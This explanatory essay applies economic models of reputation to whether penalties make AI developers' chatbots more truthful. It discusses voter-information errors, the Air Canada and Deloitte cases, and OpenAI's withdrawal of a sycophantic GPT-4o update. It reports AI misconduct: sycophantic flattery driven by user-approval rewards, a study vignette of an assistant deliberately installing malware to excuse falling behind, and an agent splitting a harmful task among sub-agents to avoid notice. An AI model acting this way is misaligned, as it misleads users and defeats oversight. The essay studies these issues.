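A dealer who is about to retire has little to fear from angry customers. In a 1990 chapter on corporate culture, the economist David Kreps showed how such a dealer could still have a reason to be honest, if the reputation belongs to the business and he can sell it.

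*Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of the chapter, gives the payoffs when a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he is honest, each gets 1, but if he cheats her, he gets 2 and she loses 1. Suppose nobody trusts a seller again once he has cheated. A seller who expects to stay in business then compares 2 now with 1 in every period, which is worth 1/(1 − d) in total, where d is the discount factor, so he is honest if d is at least a half. A seller who will leave after one period cheats.

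Now suppose that buyers trust a name, which the seller bought for a price P. If he deals honestly, he can resell it for P and ends up with 1. If he cheats, nobody will buy the name, and he ends up with 2 − P. So he does better by being honest if P is more than 1, however soon he leaves. The car dealer might earn 500 dollars from a last lie, with a 60 per cent chance that it comes out before he sells the business. The name must then be worth more than about 833 dollars to keep him honest. If the lie comes out after the sale, the new owner suffers for it.

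The arrangement is fragile, since each owner pays for the name only because they expect the next owner to do the same. According to the summary, the same model has other equilibria, including one in which buyers never trust anyone because they expect to be cheated.

Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, stresses that the firm in this theory is an intangible name that a series of short-lived owners have an interest in protecting. Kreps was mostly concerned with employers, who have to treat their employees fairly in situations that no contract covers. Employees can hold an employer to this only if both sides share an understanding of what counts as fair, which Kreps thought a firm's culture supplies. A firm whose chatbot answers questions that nobody anticipated has the same difficulty, because its customers may disagree about whether a confident wrong answer is a lie, a mistake or something they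 should have expected.

Customers may also not know that a business has a new owner. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) shows that firms will then buy and sell names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. An incompetent newcomer may be willing to pay as much for a good name as a competent one, because only the competent one could earn it through work instead. The market still rewards good work to some extent. In the model in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

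### Reputations that many sellers share

A collective reputation is one shared by many members or products, any of which can damage it for the rest. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) assumes that people judge a member partly by the group because they know only some of what the member has done. If they knew everything, the group's reputation would not matter, and if they knew nothing, no member would have a reason to behave well.

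Applied to a town's car dealers, the model works as follows. Some dealers never lie, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who lie when it pays. Each month a dealer meets a new buyer. If he has ever lied, she finds out with probability x. He earns B from a buyer who trusts him and a smaller amount, b, from one who is cautious, and he can gain a further G by lying to either. An opportunist who lies every month gains G each month, and from the next month on he loses B − b whenever the buyer knows about him. With d as the discount factor, which here includes the chance that he stays in business, honesty pays if

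G < x × d × (B − b).

Suppose B is 300 dollars, b is 100, x is 0.5 and d is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 90 dollars, so an opportunist who could gain 60 by lying tells the truth, but only if buyers trust dealers with clean records. Suppose they do so when the chance that such a dealer is honest exceeds 60 per cent. If a fifth of dealers never lie, a fifth always lie and 4 per cent are replaced by newcomers each month, the town can settle into either of two states.

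| | Opportunists tell the truth | Opportunists lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dealer with a clean record is honest | 88% | 32% |
| How buyers treat a dealer with a clean record | They trust him | They are cautious |
| Average monthly loss that deters lying | 90 dollars | Nothing |
| What an opportunist earns each month | 300 dollars | 160 dollars |

In the dishonest town, buyers are wary of everyone, so an opportunist has no trust to lose, though he would earn more in the honest town.

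Tirole also showed that one bad month can move a town from the honest state to the dishonest one for good. Suppose a jump in petrol prices makes a flattering figure so valuable that all the opportunists lie for a month. Afterwards their records are no longer clean, and they have no reason to stop. Even if every newly arrived opportunist were honest, buyers would not trust a clean record again for 12 months, until enough of the old ones had left. A newcomer who faces 11 months of distrust gains about 412 dollars in present value by lying during them, and risks at most 314 dollars of later profit. So he lies, the next newcomer does the same, and the distrust never ends. A month-long crackdown doesn't help, because it ends long before buyers regain their trust.

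A company's products are a slightly different case, because the buyer of a new car doesn't know who assembled it and can only avoid the brand. In Tirole's model, workers are careful because the company may find out who was careless and dismiss them. A company with a good name charges more, so its workers earn more and have more to lose. A chatbot has no wages to lose, so correcting it depends on whether its developer has enough reason to retrain or withdraw it.

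The Volkswagen scandal shows how large the shared part of a reputation can be. In 2015 it came out that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests, so the cars gave testers false readings. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the scandal reduced the other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 per cent and the value buyers placed on their vehicles by an average of 2,057 dollars. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in sales at firms a scandal might taint with the change at firms it should not affect.

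Buyers may have had some reason for this, since the methods or pressures that led one German manufacturer to deceive the testers for years might have existed at the others. As in Tirole's model, people who can't see a firm's own record judge it by the records of firms they think are similar. But an honest carmaker lost the same sales as a dishonest one that nobody had caught.

### Dropping a bad name

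A bad reputation hurts only someone who has to keep the name attached to it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies online communities, where anyone can take a new name with a few keystrokes. It quotes a 1998 news report about "Kim", who said she was 15 and for months deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards many parents stopped posting. The group began to check that newcomers had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

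In their model, players meet a new partner in each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. A player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 2 and leaves the partner with −1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name. If names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a player can exploit a partner, get 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as an apparent newcomer.

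Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes exploit them. Let a be the share of players who leave and are replaced in each round, and r the share of meetings with newcomers in which an established player exploits the newcomer. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − a and then loses 2 with probability r. An established player meets a newcomer with probability a and gains 1 with probability r. Keeping an old name is therefore worth r × (2 − a) in the next round. Someone who cheats and changes names loses this if they are still playing, so cheating doesn't pay if

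r × (1 − a) × (2 − a) ≥ 1.

If a tenth of players leave each round, established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings, and the group loses about 5 per cent of what it could have earned. If a quarter leave, it loses about 14 per cent. In general, the loss is a/(2 − a), where a is the share of players who leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to be exploited too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

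An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to let an intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym for each community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. Members could then stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new pseudonym.

The developer of an AI model can also rename it or replace it with a new version. Suppose a customer is worth 100 dollars a month to the developer, as the taxi company was to the dealer, so that losing her for good over a falsehood costs 900 dollars. If she judges each version separately and returns when the next one appears after three months, the developer loses only 244 dollars. A falsehood that earned the developer 500 dollars would then pay even if she were certain to discover it.

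The comparison with pseudonyms is imperfect because a person who changes names is still the same person, while a new version of a product may be more truthful than the old one. Customers therefore have some reason to give a new version a fresh start, and the same reason to doubt that it deserves the old version's good name. Developers usually put their own name on each version, and that name is much harder to replace. Customers who keep track of the developer's record can punish it for what earlier versions told them.

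If customers can't connect one version with another, they can still protect themselves, for example by paying less for each new model at first or trusting it only with small tasks. Friedman and Resnick's analysis favours the lower price, because the money the newcomer gives up goes to somebody else, while a period of small tasks delays the benefits for everyone. An honest developer that releases new versions often would face these lower prices or limits most often.

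### Whom customers blame

When a chatbot gives a customer a false answer, she may blame the chatbot or any of several companies behind it. These include the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, such as an airline, which uses it in a service. How she responds depends on which one she blames.

| Whom she blames | What she is likely to do | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| That one conversation | Start another and ask again | Nobody |
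| The model version | Use another version or wait for the next | The developer, briefly |
| The brand | Switch to a rival assistant | The developer |
| The developer | Avoid all of its products | The developer, more heavily |
| The deployer | Take her business elsewhere | The deployer |
| AI in general | Rely less on any AI | Every developer and many deployers |

People can easily blame a false answer on the particular conversation, because the same model may answer the same question correctly the next time. But this holds no one responsible, as if a buyer cheated by a salesman went back to him another day.

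*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results on how people choose between these targets. In a study by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about a human, an AI or a corporation whose decision put others at risk. When harm followed, they blamed the AI least. Other studies found that people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. But in a study of car accidents with 248 participants, people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. These findings are compatible if people look for a responsible human or company behind a machine and blame the machine when the story doesn't include one.

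In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told a man buying tickets after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The publicity probably did the airline more harm than the payment. The decision did not name the chatbot's developer, so readers of the news did not learn whom to avoid.

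In 2025 the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the federal government. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. This time people could identify the developer, but Deloitte still paid the refund. It had put its name to the report and could have checked the references.

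Blaming the deployer makes sense, because the deployer chose the model and dealt with the customer. It can also put indirect pressure on developers. An airline that buys thousands of hours of AI service is like the taxi company that buys a car every month, because its business is worth a lot and it has the staff to test what it buys. But the pressure reaches the developer only if the airline concludes that the model was at fault, rather than its own instructions or failure to check.

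### Judging all AIs by one

Manoli and colleagues tested how far blame for one AI extends to others. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its falling behind, and its co-workers got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them.

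The second experiment, with 684 participants, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that pilot participants found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. Participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how much higher immorality ratings were among those who read about the misconduct.

| Who misbehaved | Increase for the assistant | Increase for its group |
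|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (first experiment) | 1.90 | 1.19, for chatbot assistants |
| Human (first experiment) | 2.63 | 0.82, for human assistants |
| AI named Ezal (second experiment) | 2.79 | 1.10, for AIs in general |
| Human named Ezal (second experiment) | 2.88 | 0.10, for humans in general |

In the first experiment, the misconduct explained about 13 per cent of the variation in how people rated the group, and the difference between chatbots and humans could be due to chance. In the second, the group's rating rose clearly for AIs and hardly at all for humans, a modest effect that explained about 4 per cent of the variation.

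Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but see humans, whom they know well, as varied. However, participants who had read about the AI's misconduct still rated AIs in general at 3.61 for immorality, while ratings for humans in general were above 4 whether or not the human had misbehaved. So AIs started with a better reputation than humans, but theirs was easier to damage.

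Longoni and colleagues found a similar pattern with mistakes instead of misconduct. According to Manoli and colleagues' summary, Longoni's team ran 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's failure lowered people's opinion of other algorithms with similar duties more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and also found that people saw algorithms as more alike than humans are. These mistakes are closer than misconduct to a chatbot giving wrong information, because nobody in the stories meant any harm.

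People who reason this way may sometimes be right, because two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, and a falsehood from one is then good evidence about the other. The inference is weaker when the models differ. People might learn to make this distinction with experience, which many of Manoli and colleagues' participants may have lacked, as only about a fifth to a quarter used AI or robots at work. Their experiments also measured opinions right after a short story, and someone who thinks worse of AIs in general may keep using one that has worked well for her.

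### Why shared blame makes developers less careful

Spillover harms innocent developers, but it doesn't by itself weaken anyone's reason to be careful. Losing the same number of customers would have deterred Volkswagen equally whether or not its scandal also hurt other carmakers. Developers have less reason to be careful when customers see no better alternative, because those customers have less reason to leave after a failure.

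Suppose five developers each earn 10 million dollars a year. A careless developer has a 50 per cent chance of a public failure, in which its model gives many customers false information. Taking care would prevent the failure. If customers blame that developer alone, 30 per cent of its customers move to its four rivals. If they blame AI in general, they have no reason to switch, but 5 per cent of every developer's customers stop using AI.

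| | Customers blame one developer | Customers blame AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the developer that failed | 3 million | 0.5 million |
| Effect on each rival | Gains 0.75 million | Loses 0.5 million |
| Most that the developer would pay for care | 1.5 million | 0.25 million |

If care costs 1 million dollars, a developer takes it only when customers blame the developer that failed. When they blame AI in general, a failure costs the five developers 2.5 million in total, or an expected 1.25 million given the 50 per cent chance. Care would still be worth its cost to the group, but no single developer would pay for it. A developer with most of the market would come closer to paying, because most of the lost customers would be its own.

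Real customers probably fall between the two columns. In Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, the AI that misbehaved lost much more reputation than AIs in general did, so people direct most of their blame at the offender when they know which one it was.

Shared blame also makes lies less likely to come to light. A rival who gains customers by exposing a liar has a reason to look for lies. But a German carmaker that had learned of Volkswagen's software before 2015 would have had a reason to keep quiet, since the scandal cost firms like it a third of their sales. Similarly, a developer that discovers a rival's model deceiving users gains by publicizing this if customers switch to its own model, but loses if they trust both less.

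## Whether penalties on AI developers change what models say

If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, six things have to happen before that mistake makes a later version of the model more truthful. Somebody has to notice the error, and enough users or journalists have to hear about it. Customers, investors or staff then have to withdraw their support, or a regulator has to act, and the developer has to lose more than it gained by leaving the fault alone. It then has to retrain the model, and the retraining has to improve the model's answers in general as well as the one about the deadline. If each step happened 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a false statement would lead to a more truthful model about 26 per cent of the time. The figure for a lying car dealer was 41 per cent, because only four steps lead from his lie to his loss, and he can stop lying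 without any retraining.

The developer usually isn't trying to deceive the voter. Its gain, the g in the dealer's condition, is mostly the money it saves by not looking for such errors, plus whatever it earns if people enjoy the false answers.

### Who notices a wrong answer

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), a summary by the nonprofit's founder, reports that in a sample of October answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were wrong or outdated and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter. A misled voter might, for example, miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. More than half of the wrong answers would therefore probably do no harm, and voters would have no occasion to discover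 them. A voter who finds the polling station closed discovers the error, but she may not remember where she got the date.

The wording of a chatbot's answer gives a reader little help in judging whether it is accurate. The research firm Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news in 2026. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that many of the wrong or biased answers sounded confident, which made them more misleading.

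In both cases testers found the errors by asking thousands of questions and comparing the answers with the facts. Such testing can catch errors for users, and it sometimes leads to repairs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. It also mentions that injuries at US mines fell once operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. But testers need questions with known answers, so they can check a registration deadline much more easily than a chatbot's opinion of somebody's business plan.

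Voting answers have embarrassed AI developers more than once. In a test that Fortune (2024) covered, reviewers rated more than half of five models' answers to voting questions as inaccurate and 40 per cent as harmful. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported that nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. These results show that two and a half years of bad publicity had not removed the problem. The fall in the percentages doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the tests used different questions and standards.

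### What happens once an error is public

Editors compile public databases of AI incidents largely from news reports, so the databases contain only failures that somebody noticed and publicised. Yet *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only 48 of 962 such incidents, or 5 per cent, were tagged with a response from a developer, a deployer or anyone else. The true share is probably higher, since a company can fix a fault without announcing it.

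Bad publicity seems to affect deployers more directly than developers. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found damage to the deployer's reputation in almost 90 per cent of its cases. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the deployer often took the system offline. One severe case involved a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in Watsonville, California. Taking a chatbot offline stops its false statements but doesn't make the underlying model more truthful, and the developer can go on selling that model to other dealers. The true share of severe cases is probably much lower, because newspapers rarely report chatbot errors that don't embarrass anyone.

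### Whether investors punish false answers

The best-known case is an error by Bard, the chatbot that Google introduced in February 2023. A promotional video showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The news site ForkLog points out that another telescope had photographed such a planet in 2004. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9 per cent in a day, cutting its market value by 100 billion dollars.

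Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attribute the fall in Alphabet's shares partly to a company event that disappointed investors and left them worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The large fall may therefore not have been a penalty for Bard's false statement alone. ForkLog reports that Microsoft's shares rose by 3 per cent. Investors had reason to read the error as a sign that Google's technology was behind, and a company can respond to that worry by releasing products faster, which leaves less time to check them. Google, however, said the incident showed the importance of rigorous testing.

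The Bard error appeared in an advertisement, where anyone could see it and check it. The same error in a private conversation would probably not have affected Alphabet's share price.

Researchers look for a more general pattern by calculating abnormal returns, which are a share's gains or losses beyond what the market's movement would predict. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US banks and financial firms and found an average abnormal loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. With only five firms, one disaster could account for most of the average. The firms with incidents also had lower cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some of them may already have been in trouble. They were users of AI, so their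 losses don't show what the developers of the systems lost.

Research on cyberattacks casts doubt on such large figures. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* measured abnormal returns around incidents reported between 2012 and 2022. Share prices swing more widely than usual after bad news, and firms' shares tend to move together, so simple methods can make chance movements look like an effect. After correcting for both, the study found no statistically significant loss across the market. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow the same pattern, but a sample of five firms is too small to rule it out.

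*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks and concludes that share returns reflect at least one kind of AI risk, but not all kinds in the same way. Its information environment category closely tracks news about governance and regulation, and the paper interprets a high value as a sign of clearer policy. The category therefore provides little evidence about whether investors punish a company whose chatbot gives false answers.

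### What companies tell investors beforehand

Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed that kind of risk. Publicly traded US companies must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would think important, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as such a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

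One possible explanation for the smaller reaction is that investors allowed for the risk when they first read the warning, so the company bore part of the penalty in advance. But if every company prints a similar warning, investors can't use it to tell which companies are careful, and the advance penalty falls on careful and careless companies alike. The warning then works like a car dealer's notice that all mileage figures are approximate, which protects him against complaints but gives him no reason to check the figures.

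Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made before and after them.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents, and only 1 per cent led a company to revise its warning to address the incident. What the filings cover depends heavily on who is harmed. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors and attacks, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the public's sources of information. Investors can therefore learn of a false answer that provokes a lawsuit, because it is a business risk. They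 probably won't learn of many small falsehoods that leave the public slightly worse informed, because no single person loses enough to make the company pay.

### Whether customers leave

Some people expect competition to keep developers honest, because a company that hopes to sell AI services for decades has a lot of future business to lose. Suppose ten million people each pay a developer 20 dollars a month, and money loses a twentieth of its value for each month of delay. Losing one subscriber for good then costs the developer 380 dollars. If it can remove a certain kind of false answer for 50 million dollars, doing so pays if more than about 1.3 per cent of subscribers would otherwise leave. On these figures, a developer that plans far ahead should be quick to correct falsehoods that annoy its customers.

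The calculation changes if some customers like the falsehoods and would leave once the answers became more honest. The table shows how many other subscribers must then be ready to leave over the false answers before removing those answers is profitable.

| Subscribers who would leave if the false answers stopped | Subscribers who must be ready to leave if they continue |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
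| 1% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 11.3% |

Even a mild preference among users for pleasing answers can matter more to a developer than the cost of correcting the model. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, and experiments suggest that many people enjoy this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model's ability and integrity more than those of a model that flattered them less. The paper warns that such preferences may reward developers for sycophancy despite its risks.

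In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If customers of three competing developers divided in the same way, the flattering developer could lose 39 per cent of its customers and still have a third of the market.

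Few users seem that disappointed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 1.29 per cent of the discussions it studied described sycophancy as a problem for trust. One user complained that they couldn't trust ChatGPT's evaluations, while others valued its emotional support. The percentage is a share of discussions, so it doesn't show how many users left. The experiment is also limited, because a short conversation would not reveal whether people tire of flattery after months.

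Customers who want to leave a developer need a better alternative. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes an earlier test in which eight AI search tools were asked to identify news articles and their publishers. They answered more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries incorrectly, and even the best tool, Perplexity, was wrong 37 per cent of the time. The Next Web says these numbers have not improved, but it bases this on the Forum AI study, which asked different questions.

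Rivals differed more in the 2026 voting test. Claude's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. A voter who knew this could more than halve her risk of a wrong answer by switching from Copilot to ChatGPT. Few voters would find this out on their own, which is another reason published comparisons that name the products matter. Even with such comparisons, someone who pays for Claude because it writes good software has little reason to cancel over a question she asks every two years.

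Competition can give a developer a stronger reason to be truthful to some customers than to others. A business that uses a model to write software learns quickly if the software fails, and it may spend enough that losing it would hurt the developer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may never learn whether the advice was sound, and she may prefer the answer that flatters her.

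### When a regulator acts

A legal sanction doesn't depend on customers leaving. In the autumn of 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. News of the investigation came one day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

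Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Customers see only a model's answers, but a regulator can read internal documents and learn whether a developer knew about a fault before selling the product. This would help distinguish a lie by the company from a mistake by its model, which customers can rarely do. A fine would also hurt a developer even if it lost no customers.

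However, the FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, such as misleading users or charging them unfairly. If a chatbot gives a wrong registration deadline, that alone is probably not a deceptive practice by its developer. The developer would be more exposed if it had advertised the chatbot as a reliable guide to voting, so the threat of a penalty may do more to restrain advertising than to improve the answers. The investigation, which began in the summer, had also reached no finding by the end of October.

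An investigation can harm a company's reputation long before any ruling. Anthropic received the demand for testimony on the day it was pitching its shares to investors before a planned stock market listing. The company warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies tend to write such warnings broadly to protect themselves, so this is weak evidence about what Anthropic will do, but it does mean the company thinks legal pressure could change its models.

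Anthropic also told investors that it expected to keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. If investors believe this, they will attribute an investigation to politics and learn little from it about the company's honesty. A developer that expects officials to pursue it whatever it does also has less reason to change, just as mistaken penalties weaken a dealer's reason to be honest.

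### How OpenAI came to withdraw a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose and why the company's tests missed it. During the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

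A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.76. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Training then makes flattery more common across the model's answers, although nobody at the company asked for it.

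The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the model on the basis of the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. Users' short-term preferences had therefore favoured a less honest model both in training and in the decision to release it.

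OpenAI completed the release by Friday, 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the complaints that followed. When a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

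The speed with which OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update supports the view that developers with a lot to lose react to bad publicity. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault could affect many people before a regulator asked for documents. Complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring were enough to prompt the withdrawal, which the company did not attribute to lost subscribers or revenue. This suggests that a developer may act on an expected loss long before one appears in its accounts.

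The users who complained also had an unusual advantage, because they could compare the model with the version they had used the week before. If the flattery had grown a little with each of OpenAI's five major updates to the model, fewer people might have noticed.

Public attention also led OpenAI to give a better explanation. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the company's first account as thin but welcomed the second as much more thorough (Willison, 2025). Outsiders learned about the missing test and the overruled experts only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

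### Whether a correction spreads

OpenAI used three kinds of correction, which reach different distances into the model's behaviour.

| Correction | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The instructions for each conversation | The tendencies that training produced |
| Return to the earlier version | Everything the update had altered | Any faults of the earlier version |
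| Changes to training and testing | Later models | Whatever the new rewards and tests fail to measure |

The first two fixes were quick, and neither taught the model anything new about honesty. Changes to training could do more. OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let problems such as deception and hallucination (the invention of false facts) stop a launch. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress. If the company keeps its promise, a complaint about flattery will have led it to check for other kinds of falsehood too. This is the strongest evidence in the case that a penalty can have general effects, but it rests on OpenAI's own description of its plans.

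A developer can also satisfy its critics with a narrow fix. After bad publicity about voting answers, it could direct every question about voter registration to an official website. Voters would then get the right deadline, but the model would be just as likely to make up other facts, such as a museum's opening hours. Retraining can be just as narrow if the developer rewards better answers only to the questions that journalists asked.

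Penalising only the lies that people notice can favour the ones they don't. So a developer that wants to know whether a correction has spread has to test the new model on questions not used in the retraining, including some on which users would not have noticed an error. For sycophancy, it could ask the model to judge a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the two verdicts. OpenAI's longer account describes no test of whether its correction had spread.

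## Whether an AI agent can have a reputation of its own

Any penalty for a chatbot's false answers falls on its developer or deployer. But companies have begun to use AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as buying, booking and negotiating on their own. If a car dealer let an agent sell his cars, buyers could keep a record of how it behaved and refuse to deal with it if it was dishonest, as a town can with a dishonest dealer.

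For the record to keep the agent honest, the agent needs a lasting identity, so that what it does today counts against it tomorrow. Other people have to be able to read the record. The agent also needs a stake in future dealings, so that it loses something when buyers turn away, and its behaviour has to respond to that stake. A human dealer meets these conditions without trying. He has one body and one memory, his neighbours talk, he needs the income, and he worries about losing it. An AI agent's identity is less stable, because its owner can copy it, wipe its memory or replace the model behind it overnight.

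### What a record should follow

Researchers have proposed several kinds of identifier for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests one that links an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The ID in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) also contains a hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's main parameters and software version. The hash changes if any of these change.

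These proposals attach the record to different things, and each choice leaves a way for the record to mislead.

| What the record follows | How a bad record can fail to follow the agent | How a good record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One chat session | The session ends | It says little about the next session |
| A registered name | The owner registers another name | The owner puts a worse model behind the name |
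| A model version | A tiny change to the model produces a new hash | Another owner gives the same model dishonest instructions |
| The owner | The owner sets up a new company | An honest owner runs an unreliable agent |

If the dealer's agent overstates a car's fuel economy, the dealer can alter one parameter of the model, which changes the hash but leaves the agent's behavior much the same. Other dealers may be using exact copies of the original model with honest instructions, and a record tied to the hash would damage their reputations too.

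An ID that combines an agent's name, hash and owner would let a buyer see that the agent had a good reputation but that its owner had replaced the model last week. The 2025 framework includes all three. But the more an agent's record depends on its owner, the more it reflects the owner's reputation rather than the agent's.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among sub-agents so that none of them does anything obviously wrong. An ID could link the sub-agents' actions to the original agent. The paper also warns that someone could steal an ID and use up the good reputation its owner had earned.

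### What exists in 2026

Most of the directories that *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares help people find agents and learn what they can do. For example, Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses an "agent card", a file in which an operator describes an agent's abilities and says where to reach it. Because the operator writes the card, it is closer to an advertisement than to a reputation.

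ERC-8004 is a standard meant to supply the missing record. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for independent checks of their work. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner and operators can rate it. A client can withdraw a rating, but the rating stays on the ledger.

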